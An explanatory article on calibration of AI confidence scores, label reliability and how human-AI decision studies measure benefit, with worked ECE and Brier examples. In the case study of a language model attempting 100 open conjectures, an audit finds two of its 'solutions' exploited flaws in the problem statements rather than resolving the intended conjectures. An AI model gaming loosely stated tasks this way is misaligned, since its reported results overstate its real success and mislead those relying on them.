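# Calibration of model confidence scores and the reliability of decision-support evaluations

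## Confidence scores, labels and the evaluation of AI-assisted decisions

Many AI systems give each answer a confidence score, a number meant to be the probability that the answer is correct. For example, a program that reads chest scans might output "malignant, 90%". Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are correct, so that about nine in ten answers scored at 90% are right.

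To find out whether a system like this helps people, researchers usually run an experiment in which participants work through a set of cases with and without the AI's output. The researchers mark both sets of answers against recorded labels and report the difference as the benefit of the AI. This method relies on many assumptions, including that the confidence scores shown to participants and the recorded labels are reliable.

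### What a classifier outputs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might classify a nodule (a small spot on the lung) in a CT scan as "benign" or "malignant". Many classifiers compute a probability for each category, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and output the most probable category. If a classifier assigns 0.90 to malignant and 0.10 to benign, it outputs "malignant" with a confidence score of 90%.

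A confidence score of 90% can only be checked over a group of patients, because a single nodule is either malignant or not, and neither result proves the score right or wrong. If the model gives 90% to 200 nodules, about 180 of them should be malignant. If only 120 are, the score was too high, even though the label "malignant" was still more likely to be right than wrong.

Some numbers shown with a model's answer look like confidence scores but aren't. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked high-school students to look for osteoarthritis on knee X-rays with help from a classifier. The students saw the classifier's answer alongside a percentage calculated as |2p − 1|, where p is the model's output probability. This formula gives 80% instead of 90% for the nodule above, and 0% for a probability of 0.5, which means the two categories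 are equally likely.

### The label and the truth

To mark the answer "malignant" right or wrong, we compare it with a label, the one answer recorded for each case in the dataset. Suppose that four radiologists look at the scan and rate how suspicious the nodule is from 1 to 5. They give 5, 4, 4 and 2. The median is 4, so the dataset records the label "malignant". The truth depends on whether the nodule contains cancer cells, but the radiologists examined only the scan that the model was given, not the cells themselves.

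In *Fusion of Radiomics and Gated Graph Attention Network*, Guo, Yu and Yin (2026) trained a lung-nodule classifier on the LUNA25 collection, where "malignant" means that a laboratory examined the tissue and "benign" means that the nodule stayed stable for years on later scans. They tested it on LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of chest scans with ratings from up to four radiologists. For the test, they counted a nodule as benign if its median rating was 2 or less and malignant if it was 4 or more, and they excluded the nodules in between from the scoring.

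The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.891 on held-out LUNA25 cases to 0.702 on LIDC-IDRI. (AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen malignant case above a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) This result doesn't show how much of the fall came from the labels, because the images changed too.

Only a small part of LIDC-IDRI has firmer evidence behind it. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025), a lung-screening paper, found 77 cancers confirmed by biopsy or surgery and 36 non-cancer cases with suitable follow-up, and used median ratings for other nodules. *NodMAISI* (2025) also used labels derived from the radiologists' suspicion. It describes them as a proxy not confirmed by tissue, and notes that researchers have widely adopted them as a benchmark anyway.

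The reference standard is the procedure that produces the labels. It can be a biopsy, a laboratory test, a later scan, or the opinion of one or more clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US regulator's guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images, accepts any of these with a rationale. Many researchers call the reference standard "ground truth", but Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, advise against the phrase because it suggests absolute truth, when the label may be uncertain. *TRIAGE*, a framework for judging clinical AI, lists imperfect tests, follow-up that stops too early, raters who disagree, and changing medical knowledge among the reasons for this uncertainty. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, 13 of 16 guideline documents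 call for authors to define the reference standard or describe how annotators produced the labels.

The choice of label can greatly change a system's measured accuracy. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews AI systems that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. One commercial platform had a sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it detects) of 92.3% when the label was a consensus reading of the same X-ray. Its sensitivity was 47.9% when the label came from a three-dimensional scan, read by people who did not know the AI's results. In a study of human cadavers, the three-dimensional scan detected 89% of the lesions found in tissue samples, while an ordinary digital X-ray from a single angle detected only 27%, so a reading of that X-ray is a poor measure of whether disease is present. In 34 of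 the 44 studies in the review, the label was either a reading of the same image that the model received or something whose origin the reviewers couldn't establish.

### Three ways to team up

A doctor and a classifier can share the work on the nodule in different ways. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) distinguish assistance, combination and delegation.

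In assistance, the doctor sees "malignant, 90%" along with the scan and then makes the decision. This is by far the most popular arrangement. It is also the one where the score's effect depends on the doctor, who may rely on the 90%, discount it or ignore it.

In combination, the doctor and the model each give an answer and a rule merges them. The rule can be a simple vote, or it can weight the doctor's answer by the kinds of mistakes the doctor has made before. Astronomers have combined volunteers' classifications with those of a neural network in this way to find supernovae.

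In delegation, a rule assigns each case to the doctor or to the model. Online platforms moderate content this way, with a model usually catching the obviously prohibited posts and people judging the ambiguous ones. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule assigns a case to the person whenever the person's chance of being right exceeds the model's probability for its top answer. In the nodule example, if the model's 90% is accurate, the doctor should take over only if doctors get more than 90% of such scans right. Confidence scores can therefore determine who handles a case even if nobody reads them.

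Real systems mix these arrangements. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, gave human raters various kinds of AI assistance on the cases where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and measured how well the raters did.

### How researchers measure the benefit

The standard experiment on AI assistance in radiology has several readers interpret the same cases with and without the AI. The unaided readings usually serve as the control. In a crossover design, each reader interprets half of the cases with the AI and half without it, waits long enough to forget the images, then reads them all again with the conditions swapped. The FDA recommends waiting at least four weeks.

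Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) ran a large study of this kind in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*. They recruited 61 readers from 17 countries and used scans from 360 men. Each reader assessed scans from 60 of the men, both with and without AI assistance. The study had a strong reference standard, with cancers confirmed by tissue from biopsy or surgery and the absence of significant cancer confirmed by at least three years of follow-up. With AI assistance, AUROC rose from 0.882 to 0.916, sensitivity from 94.3% to 96.8%, and specificity, the share of men without significant cancer whom the readers correctly cleared, from 46.7% to 50.1%. These differences are usually taken to be the benefit of the AI.

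An average like this can hide how people do when the model is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) took questions on which the model had low confidence and separated those it got right from those it got wrong. On the questions the model got right, one form of assistance raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the questions it got wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

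Reliance is how far people follow the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, based on a comparison of the person's answers before and after the advice. A doctor who correctly judges the nodule benign but switches when the AI outputs "malignant, 90%" is over-relying. If the nodule is cancer, and the doctor starts with "benign" and keeps that answer despite the AI's output, the doctor is under-relying. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for people who adopt the AI's advice only when it is correct, or who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

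Most human-AI teaming aims for complementarity, where the human and the AI together do better than either would alone. Improving on the unaided human is not enough. In the prostate study, the AI alone had an AUROC of 0.947, higher than the readers achieved with or without its help.

### Five premises behind the conclusion

Suppose that, in an evaluation like this, the team scores higher than the doctors did alone. Concluding from this that the AI and its confidence scores help people decide requires five premises.

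1. The scores match the model's accuracy on the cases that people saw. Of the test nodules at 90%, about nine in ten have to be malignant. The choice of cases matters here, because test cases are rarely a plain sample of patients. The FDA lets study designers add extra diseased cases, or unusually difficult ones. Baltay and colleagues selected 50 knee images so that their classifier would agree with the original labels on exactly 35, which gave the students plenty of bad advice to resist. A score that is accurate for a hospital's ordinary patients need not be accurate on a set like that.

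2. The labels record the truth. If the doctor answers "malignant" and the panel's label is "malignant", the doctor gets the point, whether or not the patient has cancer. Baltay and colleagues describe how this could flatter an AI. Suppose that the people who labelled a dataset overlooked some disease, and that a model learned from their labels. The model will tend to overlook the same disease. A student who goes along with it then scores a point, and a student who correctly spots the disease loses one. The labels also determine who counts as over-reliant, since the researchers have no other way to decide which advice was wrong.

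3. People read the scores as intended. A doctor could take "malignant, 90%" for near certainty, or for a grade of how dangerous the tumour is. The prostate readers had a different number to interpret, a score from 1 to 10. Twilt and colleagues had set the scale so that each step covered a tenth of the scans in a separate reference group. A 9 therefore meant "more suspicious than about 80% of those scans", which is a rank and not a 90% chance of cancer. The readers received a guide that explained the scale, and they practised on six examinations. An evaluation that relies on instructions of this kind assumes that they worked.

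4. The human's information and errors are as the design assumes. A doctor who has cared for a patient for years knows things that no model can observe, as Nalisnick and colleagues point out, and in a reading experiment most of that knowledge is gone. The unaided prostate readers had the images and a few facts such as age, prostate volume and the result of a blood test. Designs make assumptions about mistakes as well. One method of combination treats the doctor's answer as independent of the model's output once the true category is fixed. In plain terms, among nodules that really are malignant, the doctor must be no more likely to slip on the ones that fool the model.

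5. The comparison uses the right baseline. The unaided doctor is the right one if the realistic alternative is a doctor working alone. It could also be two doctors reading the same scan, a control that the FDA accepts for some devices, or the AI working alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses "augmentation" for beating the unaided human and "synergy" for beating both the human and the AI, which is complementarity under another name. The baseline can reverse the verdict. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new experiments appear, puts human-AI teams 0.53 standard deviations above humans alone, averaged over 1,955 measured effects. For 171 of those effects the experimenters had also tested the AI by itself, and there the teams came out 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the two was better alone.

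## What calibration means and how it differs from accuracy and ranking

The first of the five premises was that a model's confidence scores match its accuracy on the cases people saw. Calibration is the exact version of this idea. A model is calibrated if, for every score p that it gives,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

The left side is the probability that an answer is correct, given that its confidence score is p. A model is overconfident if its answers are right less often than their scores imply, and underconfident if they are right more often.

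The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

### Calibration belongs to a set of cases

Calibration can only be checked over a group of cases, so a single answer can be right or wrong but not calibrated. Some user studies call single answers calibrated, which is meaningless under this definition.

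*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines calibration for any finite set of predictions, even if they all differ. The set is calibrated if the predictions add up to the number of events that occur. If a model gives five nodules probabilities of malignancy of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the sum is 3, so the predictions are calibrated if three of the nodules are malignant, whichever three they are.

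Calibration over a whole set of cases is enough for good decisions if every case has the same stakes, but not if the stakes differ. Suppose a missed cancer does more harm in young patients, and a model's probabilities are too low for the young and too high for the old. The predicted number of cancers could be exactly right while the predicted harm is badly wrong. Höltgen proves that if predictions are calibrated on each set of cases with equal stakes, the usual expected-value calculation gives the total benefit that a policy actually delivers.

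### Weaker and stronger forms

Forms of calibration differ in the groups of cases within which scores have to match outcomes. Nalisnick and colleagues describe these forms with a grouping function, which assigns every case to a group. Within each group, the model's probability for a category should equal how often that category occurs. Finer groups make the requirement stricter.

The weakest form of calibration treats all cases as one group. If 30% of nodules are malignant, the model's average probability of malignancy has to be 30%. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, calls this overall calibration and shows how little it requires. Suppose it rains every second day. A forecaster who always announces 50% passes the test, and so does one who announces 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry day.

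Confidence calibration, defined by the formula at the start of this section, groups answers by the score of the model's top category. This is what machine-learning researchers usually mean by calibration. Within a group, overconfidence in one category can still cancel out underconfidence in another. Suppose a model outputs "malignant, 90%" for 100 nodules and is right about 80, and outputs "benign, 90%" for another 100 and is right about all of them. It is right about 180 of the 200, or 90%, which matches its score. But a doctor who reads "malignant, 90%" faces a 20% chance of error, twice what the score implies.

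With three or more categories, a model's confidence can match its accuracy even if it doesn't choose the most likely category. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) gives the example of a model that always assigns probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% to three categories that actually occur 40%, 50% and 10% of the time. The model always predicts the first category with 40% confidence and is right 40% of the time, so it is confidence calibrated, although predicting the second category would be right 50% of the time.

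Grouping cases by category as well as score removes some of these problems. One version checks "malignant, 90%" and "benign, 90%" separately, which exposes the error in the nodule example. Another version, class-wise calibration, checks the probability of every category, including those the model didn't choose. Among all cases where a category received 40%, that category should occur 40% of the time.

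A model can be class-wise calibrated without being confidence-calibrated, even though class-wise calibration sounds stricter. Silva Filho and colleagues construct 40 cases in which every category occurs as often as its probability implies. In 20 of these cases, the top category scores 40%, but the model is right in only 7 (35%). The class-wise check doesn't detect this because it also counts cases where a category received 40% and another received 60%.

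A stricter form of calibration groups cases by the model's full list of probabilities. Among all cases given 70%, 20% and 10%, the three categories should occur 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Gupta and Ramdas (2021) write in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* that this is infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five categories. Few cases share the same list of probabilities, which makes the check difficult. With two categories, one probability determines the other, so the check is much easier.

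The names of these forms often cause confusion. Resin and colleagues point out that the paper introducing confidence calibration called it "perfect calibration", although it is one of the weaker forms. "Top-label calibration" means confidence calibration in one paper and the stricter check by category in another. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore hard to interpret without a definition.

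Cases can also be grouped by their own characteristics instead of by the model's output. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues describe a bank that predicts whether people will repay a loan. Suppose members of a disadvantaged community repay less often on average, and the bank assigns each of them the community's average repayment rate. These predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole but far too low for the members who are well able to repay.

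Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose multicalibration as a remedy. A multicalibrated model is approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection, and the groups can overlap. For example, the collection might contain every group defined by combining four attributes. If one of these combinations picks out the qualified members of the community, the bank's predictions must be approximately calibrated for them too. They also prove that any existing model can be adjusted to be multicalibrated without increasing its squared error.

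In the strictest form of calibration, every distinct input is its own group. A model calibrated in this sense outputs the true probability of each category given everything in the input, so no other model with the same input could do better. Nobody can check this directly on CT scans, because each scan occurs only once.

### The reference class problem

Every patient belongs to many groups, and the same risk score can correspond to different outcome rates in those groups. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, gives the example of Emily, a white woman aged 20 who receives a risk score of 8, meant as an 80% chance of some outcome. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs in 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women, and 70% of white women aged 20. The scores are calibrated by race and by age but not by sex, and Emily's own probability could be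 any of these three numbers. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which goes back to John Venn in the nineteenth century.

Using the narrowest group available doesn't settle one person's probability. Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. The risk we calculate depends on which of Sam's characteristics we match, such as age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise, and each extra one shrinks the group until only Sam is left. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, likewise say that data can provide averages over sufficiently large groups but can't measure one person's probability.

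Another response is to require calibration in every group. Hu argues that only a perfect predictor could achieve this. If a predictor makes any errors, we can define a group containing exactly the people it was wrong about, and its scores will be miscalibrated in that group.

This objection relies on hindsight. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight. The forecast looks terrible on the two dry days, but nobody could have identified those days in advance. Multicalibration therefore covers only groups that are large enough and that some fairly simple rule can identify from the data. This is a reasonable standard for a model, but it doesn't determine Emily's probability, because someone still has to choose the collection of rules.

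Dawid takes a related approach but fixes the information instead of the group. A forecaster must be calibrated on every subset of cases they could select using their own information, such as all Tuesdays after two wet days. Dawid shows that the probabilities of any two forecasters who have the same information and pass this test must agree in the long run. This comes close to defining a unique probability for each case, but only relative to that information. The probability that a nodule is malignant given the scan can differ from the probability given the scan and the patient's history, and both can be correct. Dawid adds that these ideal probabilities usually can't be computed.

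Höltgen argues that every probability depends on a chosen description of the case. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, the number presumably came from data on women with the same gene mutation, and other doctors might have used other categories. Höltgen considers such a number useful if it belongs to a set of predictions that are calibrated on the cases where people act on them. An evaluation of AI assistance therefore requires scores that are calibrated on the kinds of cases its readers will face, and it has to specify which kinds were checked. Such scores don't identify a person's one true risk, but the evaluation doesn't require that.

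### Accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Discrimination is how well the scores separate one outcome from the other. AUROC measures discrimination as the share of malignant-benign nodule pairs in which the malignant nodule has the higher score, with ties counted as half. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score would leave AUROC unchanged.

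Two extreme forecasters show how much calibration and discrimination can differ. Suppose 30 of 100 nodules are malignant, and each forecaster estimates the probability that each nodule is malignant.

The base-rate forecaster assigns every nodule a 30% probability of malignancy. It is perfectly calibrated, since 30% of those nodules are malignant. But it is useless for deciding which patients need a biopsy because every nodule gets the same score, and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

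The perfect ranker gives every malignant nodule a 99% probability of malignancy and every benign one 90%. Its AUROC is 1 because every malignant nodule scores above every benign one. But its average predicted probability is 92.7%, although only 30% of the nodules are malignant, and a patient with a benign nodule would be told there is a 90% chance that it is cancer.

Accuracy is a third way to compare the two forecasters. If each calls a nodule malignant whenever they assign it a probability above 50%, the base-rate forecaster calls every nodule benign and is right 70% of the time, while the perfect ranker calls every nodule malignant and is right 30% of the time.

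The perfect ranker is much easier to repair. If we learn from past cases that 99% means cancer and 90% means no cancer, we can replace the scores with 100% and 0% and get every case right. Relabelling can't help the base-rate forecaster, because its scores contain no information about which nodules are malignant.

### The Brier score

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. For each case, take the difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Square the difference, then average over all cases:

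Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower scores are better, and a score of 0 means that every prediction was 0% or 100% and correct. A forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true probabilities, so exaggerating or hedging doesn't help.

Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, reviews how the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the scores and the observed frequencies. Resolution, which Resin calls discrimination, is how far the observed frequencies at different scores spread around the base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. It depends only on the outcomes, so no forecaster can reduce it, but resolution can offset it.

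For the same 100 nodules, a more realistic model might assign an 80% probability of malignancy to 40, of which 24 (60%) are malignant, and 20% to the other 60, of which 6 (10%) are malignant.

- Miscalibration is 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.022.
- Resolution is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.060.
- Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210.

The Brier score is 0.022 − 0.060 + 0.210 = 0.172. Correcting the scores to 60% and 10% would lower it to 0.150 and leave AUROC unchanged.

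| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.5 | 70% |
| Perfect ranker | 0.567 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.567 | 1 | 30% |
| Realistic model | 0.022 | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.172 | 0.786 | 78% |

A perfectly calibrated model may still fall short of the best possible score. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with ten cases and three categories, using a version of the Brier score that sums the squared differences across all categories. Their model scores 0.71. Correcting its calibration would lower this to 0.52, but a model that made full use of the inputs would score 0.45. The gap remains because the model gives the same probabilities to two kinds of case that it could have told apart.

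A Brier score also needs a point of comparison. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, notes that always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25, and always predicting the base rate gives the uncertainty term. For a disease that affects 10% of patients, always predicting 10% gives 0.09, which looks impressive but requires no information about individual patients.

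A low Brier score doesn't show that a model is well calibrated. In one of Hoessly's simulated populations, predictions equal to each patient's true risk had a median score of 0.168. In another, predictions that were 10 percentage points too high had a better median score, 0.064, because the outcomes in that population were easier to predict.

Looking at calibration alone can be just as misleading. Resin re-examined a result from Gupta and Ramdas's comparison of ways to correct image classifiers' scores. The method that did best on their measure of calibration error sorts each category's scores into bins and replaces every score with the observed frequency in its bin. When Resin tested it on seven classifiers that sort pictures into 100 categories, average miscalibration fell by more than 90%, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3% and the Brier score more than doubled. The method had made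 scores in the same bin equal, so the classifiers lost much of their ability to separate the right category from the wrong ones.

### A test on 100 open conjectures

In a recent mathematics experiment, a model's confidence scores were very poorly calibrated but still seemed to contain some information. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. Half were to be little known and half moderately well known. The model had to choose conjectures it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, by proof or counterexample, and give a probability for each. It then worked on all of them for about three weeks, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. Khaitan and colleagues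 checked its solutions with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

At first count, the model had resolved 13 of the 100. An audit changed this number in three steps:

1. Eight problems had already been solved before the model gave its final probabilities. The model had solved two of them itself while preparing the list, and other mathematicians had solved six. Removing these left 92 problems, of which the model had resolved 11.
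2. Two of the 11 solutions exploited mistakes in how the list stated the problems. One statement allowed a parameter to be zero, in which case the equation imposes no condition at all. The other left out a technical condition from the original conjecture. The model had correctly answered the questions as written, but not the ones that mathematicians had asked. This reduced the count to 9 of 92.
3. Khaitan and colleagues then removed these two faulty problems and three others that had no clear true-or-false statement, which left 9 of 87.

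The model's stated probabilities on the 87 valid problems averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only 9, a success rate of 0.103. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between stated probability and success rate across bands of scores, was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by answering 50% every time.

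The model's scores were better for ranking problems than for estimating its chance of solving them. The model solved 2 of the 42 problems it rated between 50% and 59%, 1 of 19 in the 60s, 3 of 17 in the 70s and 3 of 8 in the 80s. It failed on the only problem rated 90%. AUROC was 0.714, so a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time.

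Splitting the Brier score by these bands gives miscalibration of about 0.267, resolution of 0.010 and uncertainty of 0.093. Resolution is subtracted, so the total is 0.350, which differs slightly from 0.351 because of rounding and variation within the bands. Miscalibration made up about three quarters of the score. The resolution term is a useful check on the AUROC. Correcting every band to its true success rate would have reduced the Brier score to about 0.083, only slightly better than the 0.093 from giving all 87 problems the same 10.3%.

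The evidence for the ranking is also thin, because it rests on nine successes. Five of the nine came from two clusters of closely related problems. Khaitan and colleagues kept related problems together when they estimated the uncertainty in AUROC on the set of 92, and the 95% interval ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes chance (0.5). They also don't report how much effort the model spent on each problem. Greater effort on the problems it had rated highly could have produced some of the ranking.

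The audit affected the two kinds of result differently.

| Problems counted | Resolved | Mean stated probability | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 13 | 0.624 | 0.346 | 0.494 | 0.709 |
| 92 still open when scored | 11 | 0.615 | 0.347 | 0.495 | 0.660 |
| The same 92, with two solutions rejected | 9 | 0.615 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 0.718 |
| 87 open and clearly stated | 9 | 0.617 | 0.351 | 0.513 | 0.714 |

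The model was severely overconfident however the resolved problems were counted. But changing the labels of just two problems from "resolved" to "unresolved" raised AUROC from 0.660 to 0.718. The model had rated one of them at 65%, slightly above the average, and the other at 50%, its lowest score. Counting that second problem as a success had lowered AUROC.

Because of the 50% cutoff, the list can't show whether the model solves about 10% of the problems it rates at 10%. The cutoff also means that the average gap between confidence and success rate had to be at least 39.7 percentage points, since every score was 50% or higher and the success rate was 10.3%.

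The cutoff can't explain the overconfidence by itself. If the model solved 70% of the problems it rated at 70%, and likewise for every other score, it would remain calibrated after we discarded the low scores. But the cutoff could exaggerate how overconfident the model is about open problems in general. If the model overrates some problems and underrates others, its scores could be about right on average, but the overrated problems would be more likely to pass a 50% cutoff and so would be overrepresented in the list. The cutoff may also have lowered AUROC by excluding the problems with the lowest scores. If the model would fail most of those, including them would have raised its AUROC.

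## How calibration error is measured

We measure calibration error by counting how many of the answers with a given score, such as 90%, were correct. But most classifiers give almost every case a different score, such as 0.8713 or 0.9026, which leaves only one answer to count at each, so we usually pool cases with similar scores.

### The reliability diagram and binned ECE

A reliability diagram is a bar chart that compares accuracy with confidence. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes drawing one by dividing the range of scores into intervals, called bins, and calculating the average score and the share of correct answers in each bin. The height of each bar is the share correct in its bin. If the model is calibrated, the bars follow the diagonal line on which accuracy equals confidence. A bar that stops below the line shows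 overconfidence.

Binned ECE reduces the diagram to one number. It averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the cases:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a classifier labels 200 nodules as benign or malignant. With two categories, the higher-scoring category always has a score of at least 50%, so five ten-point bins from 50% to 100% cover every answer.

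| Bin | Cases | Average confidence | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 60–70% | 20 | 0.65 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 70–80% | 40 | 0.75 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 80–90% | 40 | 0.85 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 90–100% | 80 | 0.95 | 68 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.040 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.080. The model's average confidence is 0.82 and its accuracy is 0.75, a difference of 0.07. ECE is larger because the model is underconfident in the lowest bin, and ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so this underconfidence doesn't offset the overconfidence elsewhere.

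*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes ECE as the measure that scientific publications usually report. For applications where large errors are especially harmful, it suggests the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin (0.10 here). Roelofs, Cain and colleagues write in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) that the most popular version of ECE uses 15 bins of equal width. They prefer to read the E as "estimated", because binned ECE is only an estimate of the true calibration error and can be far from it.

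### Why binned ECE can mislead

Binned ECE can miss errors because opposite errors in the same bin cancel out. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a score of 0.82 and gets 92% of them right, then gives another 50 a score of 0.88 and gets 78% right. Both scores fall in the 0.80–0.90 bin, where the average confidence is 0.85 and 85% of the answers are correct, so binned ECE is zero even though every score is off by 0.10. This can easily happen with neural networks. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) found that most scores from image-classifying networks fell into one or two of 15 equal-width bins, which sometimes made the error look too small.

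Small samples have the opposite effect and create error where none exists. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 25 cases a score of 0.5. The number of correct answers then behaves like the number of heads in 25 coin tosses, which is often 10 or 15. On average, the gap between the share correct and 0.5 is about 0.08. More generally, for n cases with a score of p, chance alone produces an average gap of about

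0.8 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

These chance gaps don't cancel across bins, because ECE adds up absolute values. A perfectly calibrated model with the same scores and bin counts as the table above would have an average ECE of about 0.045. Subtracting 0.045 from the measured 0.080 would overcorrect if some bins have large true gaps, because chance is about as likely to shrink a large gap as to widen it, which makes the upward bias smaller.

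Roelofs and colleagues confirmed this pattern by simulation. They took the distribution of scores from a real image classifier and generated outcomes with probabilities equal to those scores, so the true calibration error was zero. Across a million simulated samples of 200 cases each, binned ECE was consistently large. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models.

The bias is much smaller for a model with a large true error. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew samples of different sizes from the same 771 test items and calculated one language model's ECE on each. The average fell only from 0.263 with 50 items to 0.240 with 500. The standard deviation between samples fell from 0.038 to 0.008, but the second figure is too low because samples of 500 from a pool of 771 overlap heavily.

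Small calibration errors are much harder to interpret. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.050 for a language model with a medium reasoning budget, based on about 40–50 usable answers per run. The standard deviation across three runs was 0.049. According to the paper, this result can't be distinguished from the 0.044 measured without reasoning.

Results also depend on the number and placement of the bins. If we merge the two lowest bins in the table, their errors cancel and ECE falls from 0.080 to 0.070. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example with two equally common cases, one where the event never happens and one where it always does. Predicting 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. Changing the predictions to 0.499 and 0.501, respectively, raises the true ECE from zero to 0.499. Binned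 ECE is zero if the number of bins is odd, because both predictions fall in the middle bin, and about 0.5 if it is even, because a bin boundary separates them.

Changing the number of bins can change which of two models looks better calibrated, as it did in two studies cited by Błasiok and colleagues. When Roelofs and colleagues used standard binned ECE to choose among three methods for correcting the scores of ten image classifiers, they got the best method for only three of the classifiers.

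### Bin width and sampling noise

Wide bins allow more cancellation, and narrow bins contain fewer cases. To see how these problems trade off, suppose we divide n cases among M bins of equal width. Scores within a bin differ by at most 1/M. If the model's accuracy changes smoothly with its score, cancellation can then hide an error of order 1/M. Each bin contains about n/M cases, so chance adds an error of order √(M/n). The total is roughly

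1/M + √(M/n)

The two terms balance when the number of bins, M, is about n^(1/3), where n is the number of cases. The total error is then of order n^(−1/3). This suggests about 10 bins for 1,000 cases and 100 bins for a million. Halving the error requires eight times as many cases, compared with four times for an ordinary average such as accuracy. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that binning cannot improve on this rate.

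The smoothness assumption is essential because accuracy could otherwise jump between scores of 0.850 and 0.851, and no bin would be narrow enough to rule out cancellation. Błasiok and colleagues note that the true ECE is generally impossible to estimate from a finite sample without such an assumption.

### Better estimates of the same error

Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins, which all contain the same number of cases, give less biased estimates than equal-width bins. They also propose a "sweep" that increases the number of equal-mass bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. This avoids choosing an arbitrary number of bins but assumes that accuracy always rises with confidence. In the example with scores of 0.82 and 0.88, accuracy falls as confidence rises, so the sweep would stop at one bin and report zero error.

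Debiased estimators calculate how much error chance would produce and subtract it. This is easiest with squared gaps. In the coin-toss example, chance produces an average squared gap of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 25 = 0.01, so subtracting 0.01 gives zero on average. Roelofs and colleagues found that debiasing worked better than the sweep for perfectly calibrated models but worse for miscalibrated ones. Debiasing also doesn't prevent cancellation within bins, and a squared error is harder to interpret than an average gap.

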